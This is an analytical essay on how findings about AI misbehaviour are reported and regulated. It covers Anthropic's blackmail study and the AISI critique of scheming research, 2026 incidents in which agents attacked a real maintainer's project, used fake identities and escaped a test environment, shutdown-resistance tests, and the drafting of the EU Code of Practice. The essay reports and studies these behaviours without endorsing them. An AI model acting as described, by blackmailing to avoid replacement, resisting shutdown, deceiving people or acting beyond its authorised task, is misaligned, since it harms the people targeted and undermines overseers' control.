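Researchers who call a frontier model a black box mean that its own developer can't read it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that the heads of the largest AI companies all agree that developers can't. The Californian analysis of SB 813 wrongly attributes these "black boxes" to trade secrets. That explanation is true of many systems, and people have used the phrase in this sense for years in debates about credit scores and search engines.

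The committee's own history of auditing contains a clear example of secrecy. In the 1980s, American Airlines ran a booking program that also listed other airlines' flights, and it put American's flights at the top even when they took longer or cost more. Auditors found the rule, and the company's president defended it before Congress. Because a person had written the rule, anyone who saw it could understand it and tell the airline to remove it. If a language model recommended American's flights too often, its developer could hand over every number in the model and an auditor would still have no written rule to examine.

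The analysis then drifts unintentionally towards the researchers' sense of the word. In its examples, checking a calculator's sums is easy, but working out how much an admissions algorithm relied on essays, grades and activities is "nearly impossible" when testers see only the outputs. Access to the algorithm itself would solve this if it were a formula that multiplied each grade by a fixed weight. Access would also help with a large neural network, but the auditor would have the same difficulty as the developer in understanding how the network reached its decisions.

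Each reading calls for a different remedy. If the obstacle is secrecy, a legislature can require disclosure, protect whistleblowers or give auditors access under a duty of confidentiality. The *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024), sent to an agency of the US Commerce Department, cites research on how access to a model's weights and activations helps auditors attack it more effectively, study its internals and retrain it to see what it might do if others controlled it.

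Disclosure is not enough if even the developer can't understand how the model works. In May 2024, according to Wired-Gov, a House of Commons committee called the black box perhaps the most far-reaching challenge of AI governance. The committee concluded that where nobody can view the chain of reasoning, testers must examine the outputs more rigorously. Governments can also fund interpretability research, as the Action Plan proposes, or keep models that nobody understands out of decisions where a wrong answer would do great harm.

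For many decisions, a simpler option is to use a model that people can read, an approach that belongs to the oldest research thread Sharkey and colleagues describe. The bank's scorecard, with its 40 points per missed payment, may predict defaults slightly less accurately than a neural network, but an auditor with access could check every number in it, and the bank could give each rejected applicant the true reason.

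## Deception, loss of control and kill switches: how findings of misbehaviour are retold

Because nobody can reliably read a model's internal computations, most evidence on whether it would deceive people or resist being switched off comes from observing its behaviour. Researchers typically invent a situation in which the model would benefit from misbehaving, and record what it does. The situation takes much longer to describe than the misbehaviour, so people who repeat the finding tend to mention only the misbehaviour.

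### The blackmail study

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), the best-known study of this kind, tested 16 models from several developers. Each model played "Alex", an AI system that handled email for an invented company and could send messages without anyone's approval. In the main version, the researchers instructed Alex to serve American interests. The emails revealed that an executive called Kyle Johnson was having an affair and was about to replace Alex with a system that had a more global outlook. The researchers ran this scenario 100 times with each model and counted how often the model tried to blackmail Johnson.

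They then removed the conflict over goals, so that the new system had the same priorities and merely worked better. In a control version, they also removed the threat of replacement.

| Model | Threat and goal conflict | Threat only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 0% |
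| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The high figures come from a situation that Anthropic built to produce blackmail, and none of the 16 models blackmailed Johnson merely because it knew about the affair. Anthropic's researchers kept rewriting the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, and removed the alternatives to blackmail. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the board could not be reached, and that his likely successors agreed with him.

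The 96 per cent figure therefore does not show how often Claude Opus 4 would blackmail someone in an ordinary office. Anthropic did not claim that it did, and knew of no such case in real use. It listed the forced choice among the study's limitations and warned that the emails put all the important facts close together, which may have made the models more likely to use them.

Two further results deserve more attention than they get. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96 per cent to 37 per cent. In another version, with 500 runs, they asked it to decide first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Johnson in 6.5 per cent of the 324 runs where it concluded that it was in a test, and in 55.1 per cent of the 107 runs where it concluded that the situation was real.

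Anthropic suggested that more realistic tests might find more misbehaviour, but cautioned that a model's stated reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. The blackmail rate across the two groups combined is about 19 per cent, so raising the possibility of a test seems to have prevented most of the blackmail.

The researchers also wrote a version in which Johnson was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen and the model could cancel the call to the emergency services. Nine of the ten models whose results they reported cancelled it at least some of the time. Anthropic called this scenario "extremely contrived".

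### What the retellings dropped

Detail is first lost in Anthropic's own post. Its opening chart shows five models, all with blackmail rates of 79 per cent or more, while the full chart, much further down, includes four models at 15 per cent or less. The researchers suspect that faulty reasoning was one of several causes of the behaviour in the version without a goal conflict, but their conclusion attributes the harmful behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" and rules out error. A journalist in a hurry would probably read only the opening chart and the conclusion.

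The press had already found the story in the system card for Claude 4, which described an earlier version of the experiment. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a blog post named after the study, Willison called the blackmail one of the card's "most entertaining details". Retellings of the full study followed within days. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) said the behaviour was no anomaly, because Anthropic had found "consistent misaligned behavior" across 16 models. The phrase is Anthropic's own, but it does not convey that GPT-4o blackmailed Johnson in 15 runs out of 100, or that Llama 4 Maverick did so only with an extra line in the prompt.

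Analytics Vidhya's headline *AI Will Blackmail, Snitch, Even Kill For Its Hidden Agendas* uses "will" for things that models sometimes did in a simulation. "Hidden agendas" also changes the meaning, because in the main experiment the researchers had written the agenda into the model's instructions. The article itself is more careful, using "can" and mentioning that the people were fictional.

A short text can do much better. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Claude Blackmail Research Shows a Bigger Agentic AI Risk* mentions the controlled simulations, the conflict over goals, the pressure on the models and the absence of real cases in just two sentences. It omits there that the models' alternatives were closed off, which is probably the condition non-specialists are least likely to think of for themselves.

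Advocates took the study directly to officials. CeSIA, the French think tank, has used it in most of its presentations to policymakers.

### The comparison with ape language

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, published a month after the study, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) criticised the whole line of research behind that study. They argue that the existing experiments were too weak to show whether current models engage in "scheming", which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals.

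They compare the field to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers noted such moments but never worked out how often she would produce a sensible pair of signs by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later documented every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Funders abandoned the field after he published.

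Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdotes in research on scheming. In a famous story from GPT-4's system card, the model tricked a TaskRabbit worker into solving a CAPTCHA. People who repeat it rarely add that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing on the model's behalf.

They also think that much of the apparent threat comes from menacing cover stories. If a model is told to reach a goal at all costs and also to shut itself down, and it wavers, researchers report that it resists shutdown. A model told to recommend one dessert but given evidence that another was better might waver in the same way, and nobody would call it a threat to humanity.

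They are right in their main complaint, that the blackmail study reveals little about how often such behaviour would occur in less contrived circumstances. But they also misdescribe the study in ways that make it look sloppier than it was. In one passage they describe it as a case in which a model blackmailed an employee after learning of an affair. This omits the threat of replacement, and Anthropic's control version had shown that knowledge of the affair alone produced no blackmail. They also write that the researchers admitted in supplementary material to closing off the alternatives, but Anthropic explains this in the main text under a separate heading.

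Summerfield and colleagues anticipate several objections. To researchers who say they are worried only about future models, they point out that papers have titles such as "Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming", which describe current models. To those who think one alarming case is enough because the stakes are so high, they reply that a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out may be cheating or mistaken, and only a pattern of wrong calls can show which. They concede that AI, unlike chimpanzees, improves quickly, so releasing rough results early is sometimes right.

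Their weakest answer is to the objection that a capability for scheming is dangerous whether or not the model is inclined to use it. They reply that the risk is of a different order, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 what to do, and it still blackmailed Johnson, the fictional executive, in 37 per cent of runs. The model also had a goal to pursue in those runs, but conflicting instructions don't explain the 86 per cent rate in the version where it had no assigned goal and faced only a threat of replacement. Perhaps the model was continuing a familiar kind of story in the usual way. That would be a less sinister cause, but the blackmail would still harm a real executive.

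### A real project and a real maintainer

A year later, their own institute, AISI, accidentally obtained evidence from a less contrived setting. In late July 2026, it was measuring how well seven models could hack simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

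In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project unrelated to the test. It created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Critics who dismiss the blackmail study as "only a contrived test" are right that its rates don't carry over to ordinary use, but they have less support if they mean that the behaviour can't happen there. That description fits the British test much less well. AISI was trying to measure hacking skill, so nobody had rewritten the prompts to bring out deception, and the maintainer was a real person.

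The agents had unusual permissions. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, and it had not told the agents to avoid manipulating people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge by permitted means. The faulty prompt does not fully explain the behaviour, which also occurred in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. Critics can reasonably object that 9 runs in 43 is not the rate in normal use, but the targets were real.

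A better version of the objection is that Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was fictional. It had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI examined this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then restarted the model from just before it submitted the malicious code and simulated everything that followed.

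After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. With 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. It often gave poor reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding tools as proof that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such files.

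This work meets several of Summerfield and colleagues' demands, since it counts behaviour, varies one thing at a time and checks what the model can state about its situation. But the gap between answers and behaviour depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three of the seven models. The replays were also artificial, and the researchers excluded GPT-6 Astra from this part of the work because it recognised the simulation too often.

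The full headline of Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy* (2026), in which the AI continues "Its Cyberattack Even When Tests Flagged the Risk to Real People", conflates two events. A real maintainer was at risk in July, but the attacks that continued despite the added evidence took place in simulations that could not reach anyone. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) shows that a headline can include the fact that the attacks were simulated.

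### "Rogue", "unprompted" and "purposefully"

AISI wrote that the agents' activity showed "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours". *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026), a report for civil servants, leaves out "signs of" and says the models "went rogue", although it does mention that neither model is on sale in the configuration AISI tested. Out-Law, writing for lawyers, used the headline *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. AISI's public account says "without specific prompting", meaning that nobody told the agents to deceive anyone. The agents did have a prompt, which told them to solve a hacking challenge.

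The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected to the phrase "going rogue". "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American for its article *AI agents went rogue again*, adding that the phrase can obscure the human decisions behind the incident. She is right about those decisions, but she also leaves out that AISI had asked the agents to hack a simulated network, not a stranger's software project. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, stressed that agents from several developers had repeatedly taken routes that their operators had not authorised. The two could agree on every event in the report and still disagree about whether the agents went rogue, because the word can mean either disobeying an order or exceeding one.

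Human-like wording may matter less to the public than both sides assume. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues gave 718 Americans neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, with or without human-like wording such as "how they think". The combined evidence favoured no meaningful difference between the two wordings on 12 of 13 measures, including worry about losing control of AI.

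Another 97 people read warnings about catastrophic risk, including parts of Anthropic's blackmail study. Afterwards they were more negative about AI's effect on society and trusted safety testing less, but the evidence on whether they worried more about losing control was inconclusive. The subject matter therefore seems to have affected people more than the wording did. But they read for a single session, and the experiment did not test loaded words such as "scheming" in a report of misbehaviour or include people who draft laws.

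Lasser-Chere and colleagues focus on the people who draft laws. Their main examples of counterfeit psychological terms, which hide a difference in meaning, come from the EU AI Act. Article 5 bans AI systems that deploy "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". They think this wording leads regulators to look for what a system intended, and would rather regulators ask what outputs it produced and who configured it. They also object to Article 14, which requires human overseers to "properly understand" a high-risk system's capacities and limitations, because they think it treats a network with billions of parameters like a colleague whose reasoning one can follow.

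They make a similar complaint about NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is organised around "trustworthy" AI. People call someone trustworthy because of their stable character, so the word suggests a quality that an inspector could certify once. But a model's outputs can change when its inputs are unfamiliar, so someone has to keep checking them.

The paper is a conceptual analysis and includes no interviews with drafters and no enforcement case in which the wording misled anyone. Its examples also vary in strength. Lasser-Chere and colleagues object to "lifecycle" because it suggests a biography, but engineers have long used the word for products that nobody mistakes for people. Their criticism of "purposefully" is more serious. The Act places its duties on companies and does not require a company to have intended significant harm, but a company could still argue that neither its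 staff nor its software had any purpose to manipulate. A court would then have to consider much the same question that divides Anthropic, which writes that models "intentionally choose" harm, from Summerfield and colleagues, who doubt that such language is justified.

### From accepting shutdown to the kill switch

An AI system can't finish its task once someone has switched it off, so researchers have long asked whether a capable system would try to prevent this. In one test that Summerfield and colleagues describe, models worked through a series of maths problems and, partway through, received an instruction to shut down. Some models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even after the researchers had explicitly told them not to. The dispute over scheming is partly about whether this counts as resistance or as confusion between two instructions, but in either case the experiment tests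 what the model does.

The bills that people call "kill switch" laws are about what companies and governments can do.

| | Who acts | What it tests or requires |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown research | The model | Whether it lets a stop command take effect |
| California's SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | The developer | The ability to stop training, and to stop every copy of the model it controls |
| House bill (July 2026) | The federal government | Legal power to shut down or restrict risky models |

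SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they started training a model covered by the bill. They would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. A developer could have met the shutdown requirement by being able to cut the power to its own servers, however its model behaved in shutdown tests, because a model that overwrites a command in a test can't stop an engineer from disconnecting the power.

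The nickname "kill switch" is more misleading than the clause itself, which contained no claim about how models behave and so did not distort the research. The nickname suggests a single device that stops a model everywhere, but the bill's definition excluded copies that other people downloaded and ran themselves.

The House bill followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment to carry out the attack. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, presented this as a shift "from theory to reality" in which AI had acted against its operators' intent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the break-in primarily as a security issue, but later concluded that the models had resorted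 to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. OpenAI's later findings therefore supported the think tank's retelling, at least on this point.

Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported that a bill unveiled two days after the disclosure would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The nickname "kill switch" leaves out "restrict", which could cover much milder measures. The bill would also give the government legal authority, not a technical means of stopping a model. The government can order a company to stop a model only after someone has noticed a problem, and the company must still be able to stop it.

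In the British test, detecting the misbehaviour was harder than stopping it. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security alert came on 28 July. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert and reported no attempt by any agent to prevent this. Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents that summer had a common failure, which was a lack of monitoring.

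Stopping an agent also doesn't remove what it has left behind. In AISI's test, one agent left accounts, files and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI's agents traded passwords and ways of breaking into systems on an improvised message board, and when the company deleted the board, they built another.

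## Drafting the European Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

Researchers criticised the wording of the AI Act's ban on "purposefully manipulative" techniques after legislators had written it, but they helped draft the detailed rules for the most powerful models. The European Commission appointed 13 outside experts, several of them AI researchers, to write a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Three drafts and the final text are public, so readers can see what happened to a technical idea from one version to the next.

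### What the Act left open

Article 55 of the Act gives four duties to developers of models with systemic risk, a category that by default covers models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A single clause covers evaluation. It requires developers to use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and to include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It does not specify how hard the testers should try or who they should be. It also presupposes that standardised protocols exist, although the 2024 review by Reuel and colleagues had found evaluation methods lacking.

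*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) attributes the vagueness to timing. Legislators added general-purpose AI to the bill late, and the formal process for writing technical standards was too slow to fill in the details before the duties took effect. The Act therefore called for a code of practice, which can serve as a stopgap until European standards exist.

### Nine months of drafting

The Commission's AI Office first held a public consultation, which closed in September 2024 with nearly 430 submissions. On 30 September it opened the drafting process with a meeting of nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. One of the four working groups dealt with transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models. The other three dealt with systemic risk, including risk assessment, technical safeguards and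 company governance.

The 13 experts led these groups and wrote the text. The AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards while chairing the International AI Safety Report. Anka Reuel, the lead author of the 2024 review, was a vice-chair of the governance group. Rishi Bommasani, who had asked that highly committal policies be based on strong evidence, was a vice-chair of the group on transparency and copyright.

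Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, the first on 23 October, three weeks before the first draft appeared. The chairs met representatives of national governments and the European Parliament as well.

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) came out on 14 November, and participants sent 354 responses in the two weeks they had to comment. The chairs published the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 19 December, 21 days after the deadline. That left them about 17 responses a day to get through while also rewriting the draft. They warned readers not to treat unchanged passages as settled, since the chairs might not have got to them yet.

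The second draft drew 336 responses. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) followed on 11 March, with comments due by 30 March. The Act's deadline for the final code was 2 May, but the Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect. By then the first draft's 22 measures had become 12 commitments, ten of them in the safety chapter. Much of the reduction came from merging duties and moving details into appendices.

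The nine experts responsible for systemic risk signed the final safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Three technical ideas changed considerably before reaching it.

| Text | Evaluation and elicitation | Assessment by outsiders | Systemic risk and loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | "best-in-class level of capability elicitation" | "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" | "inability to control powerful autonomous general-purpose AI models" |
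| Second draft, December 2024 | "state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", with numerical targets | "qualified external assessors", but only for some risks | "Loss of human oversight" |
| Third draft, March 2025 | "state-of-the-art model evaluations", without targets | "independent external systemic risk assessments", unless the model is "sufficiently safe" | Risks "significant enough to warrant further assessment" |
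| Final text, July 2025 | "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" | "adequately qualified independent external evaluators", with two exceptions | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" |

### How hard testers must try

In the first draft, the chairs used "best-in-class" without defining it and asked readers how to put "high scientific rigor" into practice. Respondents wanted definitions, and the second draft supplied many. It defined a state-of-the-art evaluation as one that most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best indicators of a model's capabilities, tendencies or effects. Testers had to match what realistic misusers could get out of the model, guard against sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by the model), and have enough computing power for long and repeated runs.

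Most of this remains in an appendix to the final text. Developers must match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model and test it with tools like those its users will probably have. They must also tell the AI Office how they elicited the model and scored the tests, and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official can therefore find out, for example, which tools a model had when it failed a hacking test.

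However, the definition of "state of the art" became vaguer. Samwald and colleagues define it as the forefront of research, governance and technology, going "beyond best practice". Under the December version, a regulator at least knew whose opinion counted, but the definition would have been awkward to apply because nobody regularly polls safety researchers about particular tests. The final text also lets developers run "lighter-touch" tests during development that need not follow the appendix. That seems reasonable because they must still do a full assessment before release.

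The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) assessed the elicitation methods of eight companies, including Meta and DeepSeek, against the appendix. Its summary of the appendix is only one sentence and a list of examples, but it mentions both the misusers and the expected use. A short summary can evidently preserve conditions when the original states them as requirements.

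### How many numbers the code could bear

The second draft also contained dozens of "key performance indicators", many with numerical targets. Some only counted paperwork, such as the share of commitments for which a developer had written down its procedures (target: 100 per cent). Others tried to measure the quality of the science:

- At least 80 per cent of evaluations for the highest risk tier should be state of the art.
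- 75 per cent of evaluations should show high internal and external validity.
- Engineering hours spent on elicitation for the highest tiers should reach 75 per cent of those spent on the company's largest non-safety project.
- Exploratory safety research should take up 10 per cent of a large developer's research hours.

The chairs called the indicators preliminary and invited criticism. The targets were easy to criticise. For example, a developer could meet the target that 80 per cent of its evaluations for a serious risk be state of the art by running fewer evaluations. If six of its ten evaluations are state of the art, it misses the target, but if it drops three of the
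 weaker ones, the share rises to six out of seven, or 86 per cent.

The target for engineering hours was worse. If a company's largest commercial project took 100,000 hours, elicitation would have to take 75,000. A team that automated the work and did it equally well in 20,000 hours would miss the target. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objected that such percentages could lock in current methods at the expense of better techniques and automation. The paper was right about this, although developers have an obvious interest in avoiding targets. Hours are a proxy for good elicitation, and the chairs had promised to avoid "unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics".

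In December the chairs still expected the final code to be more detailed, especially in its indicators. Twelve weeks later they had removed every indicator and told participants not to expect any in the final version. They had strengthened the reporting commitments instead.

The final text kept some numbers. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and, except in special cases, doesn't let a developer delay outside evaluators' publications by more than 30 business days. An official can check both by counting days. To check whether 75 per cent of a company's evaluations have high validity, the official would have to judge each evaluation, and the percentage would add very little to those judgements.

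The targets disappeared while most of the conditions on testing stayed, which is the opposite of what research on trading zones predicts. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the drafters had set the targets themselves rather than passing on measurements from a study.

### Who checks from outside

Under the first draft, the AI Office or "appropriate third-party evaluators" would have tested models before release. The chairs were unsure who would qualify and asked how the code should deal with the "current immaturity of the industry".

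The chairs recorded in the second draft that respondents disagreed. Developers argued that there were too few evaluators and feared that the measure would amount to a system of official approval before release. Other participants wanted mandatory outside testing. The chairs settled on requiring outside testing only where the developer lacked the expertise to assess a risk, or could not show that the new model added no risk beyond that of models already on sale. The developer would initially have made both judgements itself.

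The third draft made outside assessment the default, with an exception for models that were "sufficiently safe". Two summaries of this change contradict each other. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed it because developers would find it harder to "self-exclude". LexisNexis reported in the headline of *EU AI Act* (2025) that the draft "narrows third-party evaluations". The wording of the commitment supports the institute's reading, although a loose interpretation of "sufficiently safe" could have exempted many models. A legislator who read only one of these summaries would have had no reason to suspect that another contradicted it.

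The think tank interface then proposed that developers should be exempt from outside assessment only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. The final text has a similar exception for developers that search early and fail to find one, and gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days, which is four weeks. This close resemblance doesn't prove that the proposal was the source. A developer that finds no assessor must treat the missing assessment as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception covers models that are similar to, and no riskier than, a model that has already met certain conditions.

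The final text also weakened the requirements for outside assessment, which moved from a separate commitment in the second and third drafts to part of an appendix. The third draft called for outside assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations. The appendix requires only the evaluations, so an outsider need not review the developer's wider case for releasing the model. The second draft's list of qualifications for assessors included a conflict-of-interest policy. The final list covers only expertise, security and confidentiality, though the evaluators must still be "independent".

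The second draft would have given outsiders "non-restrictive" access to a model after its release, and the lobby paper objected to that phrase. The final text gives evaluators selected by the developer "adequate free access". This covers the model's written reasoning, where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards, though the phrase sounds weaker. The final text also shortened the maximum delay to publication from 60 days to 30 business days, or about six weeks.

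### Which risks count

The AI Act defines systemic risk broadly, as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, can spread widely, and can have large effects on the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The chairs had to turn this definition into a list that a developer could work through. The first draft named six risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination.

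The second draft reduced the list to five by making automated AI research an example of "loss of human oversight". The chairs said they preferred risks that were recognised in major international reports and that developers could assess. The reports they listed included the interim version of the scientific report that Bengio chairs, so a research summary directly informed the criteria for a legal text. The AI Office added a note that some of this material might belong in its own guidelines, because systemic risk had to mean the same thing for every developer, including those that did not sign the code.

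The chairs also corrected a confusion between capabilities and the risk they are used to indicate. The first draft had a section on "dangerous model capabilities". In the second, the chairs removed the word "dangerous" and noted that a model with such capabilities does not necessarily pose a systemic risk. For example, a model that can plan far ahead may simply be good at scheduling.

The final text requires every signatory to assess four named risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is now only one of many examples that developers must draw on when they look for further risks. CAIDP, an American policy group that took part in three of the working groups, had warned that the third draft was moving away from the Act's commitment to transparency and fundamental rights. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, made a different objection in *EU AI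 Act* (2025), that the same draft had enshrined "two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk". Both objections are partly about values, since a test can show that a model discriminates but not whether that should count as a systemic risk.

The final wording on loss of control is clearly better than the first draft's, which referred very vaguely to "issues" with "powerful autonomous" models. The final definition concerns whether people can still direct, modify or shut down a model, so a regulator can apply it without first deciding whether the model intended to resist. Researchers could accept it even if they disagree about whether current models scheme. The text then lists deception, power-seeking and other things from which such a risk "may emerge", and the word "may" is appropriate given the evidence.

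The drafters seem to have hesitated over psychological vocabulary. In the first draft, models could have a "tendency to deceive". The drafters put "deceive" in quotation marks in the second draft and removed them in the final text, although "hallucinate" still has them. The chairs did not explain these changes.

### What participants thought of it

The Ada Lovelace Institute said the safeguards had been "considerably diluted" between the first and third drafts, and complained that the code drew largely on what companies already did. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, industry bodies thought the third draft still had serious problems and found its outside assessments burdensome. Each side has a reason to complain about anything short of what it wanted, so complaints from both don't show that a text is balanced.

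*Regulating AI Agents* concludes that industry significantly shaped the code and that developers kept considerable discretion. The rules on risk tiers support the second point. Under the second draft, developers would have defined their tiers on "a fixed and comparable scale" where possible. Under the final text, each developer defines its own "appropriate" tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. Two companies could therefore put equally capable models in different tiers and both comply with the code.

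It is harder to show that companies caused any particular change. In the second draft, the chairs described competing requests but mostly did not name who made them. They made some changes that developers had opposed, such as making outside assessment the default. Some of the discretion is also sensible, because nobody knows enough to set a single scale for all risks. Still, the separate workshops gave developers a kind of contact with the drafters that most participants did not have.

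### What kind of trading zone it was

The process contained two trading zones of very different quality. Most of the 1,000 or so participants filled in surveys and attended large meetings, and each working group expected to hold three of these meetings. With hundreds of people in a group, hardly anyone could have had the long conversations that correct misunderstandings and produce interactional expertise. The chairs, the AI Office's lawyers and the developers worked together much more closely. The chairs resembled the referred experts that Collins and colleagues describe. Nobody had to take part, and the groups stayed separate. But the Act would bind developers whether or not they helped write the code, so their participation was only partly voluntary.

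The code keeps many of the conditions that determine what a test result means, as the theory predicts for clauses written in this way. The Act's clause on evaluation contains none of these conditions, but the code covers elicitation, tools, time, staff and the possibility that the model is deceiving its testers. Developers must also leave a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. Their reports must state the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for considering the risk acceptable "would no longer hold", so omitting one would breach the code.

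The comparison between these two ways of drafting is unfair, however, because a statute has to cover many subjects and survive a vote, while the safety chapter spends about 40 pages on one subject and applies to a handful of companies. A committee of ordinary officials with the same space might also have kept more conditions. Many of the code's qualifying words don't come from research. "Adequate" and "appropriate" leave the decision to whoever applies the text, whereas "matching the elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" gives a developer a specific instruction.

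### Who signed, and how the Commission applies the code

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported on 1 August that the first signatories included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, the French company Mistral AI and the German company Aleph Alpha. The number of signatories is a poor measure of safety commitments, because the code's safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Meta had announced that it would not sign. It still has to comply with the AI Act, but must show this in another way.

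CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, overstated the benefit of signing the code. It wrote that signatories receive a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a developer that follows the code is complying with the Act. The Act uses that phrase for harmonised European standards, whereas it merely allows developers to rely on a code to demonstrate compliance. The code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A company that read only CSET's summary might expect more protection than it has.

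The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have endorsed the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them for new models a year later. It must wait until August 2027 to enforce them for models already on the market, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC).

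The European Commission concentrates on whether signatories follow the code, as it promised in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). This means checking a company's framework and model reports against the code's commitments, which at least set a minimum for the tests, so the company isn't held only to its own promises. The signatories have formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, so that the code is applied consistently. Discussions there between the companies and their regulator will probably determine some of what words such as "adequate" mean in practice.

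## Drafting frontier AI bills in California and Congress

The companies that negotiated the European code knew the AI Act would bind them whatever the code contained. In California, opponents of SB 1047 could hope to block the bill, so they had less reason to improve the text and more reason to make it sound alarming.

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write a safety plan, follow it, and check whether a model could cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The state Senate passed it 32–1 in May, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). In August, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, endorsed it, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it, so a legislator who wanted to defer to eminent scientists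 would have had to choose between them.

Anyone could check a claim about the bill against its text, so the dispute helps to distinguish mistakes caused by misunderstanding from those caused by self-interest. If self-interest was the main cause, the mistakes should have favoured whoever made them and continued after the two sides had been in contact.

### Four claims about SB 1047

| Opponents' claim | Text of 3 July 2024 | Assessment | Text passed in August |
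|---|---|---|---|
| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | A senior officer certifies compliance under penalty of perjury | False | A statement of compliance, without the perjury clause |
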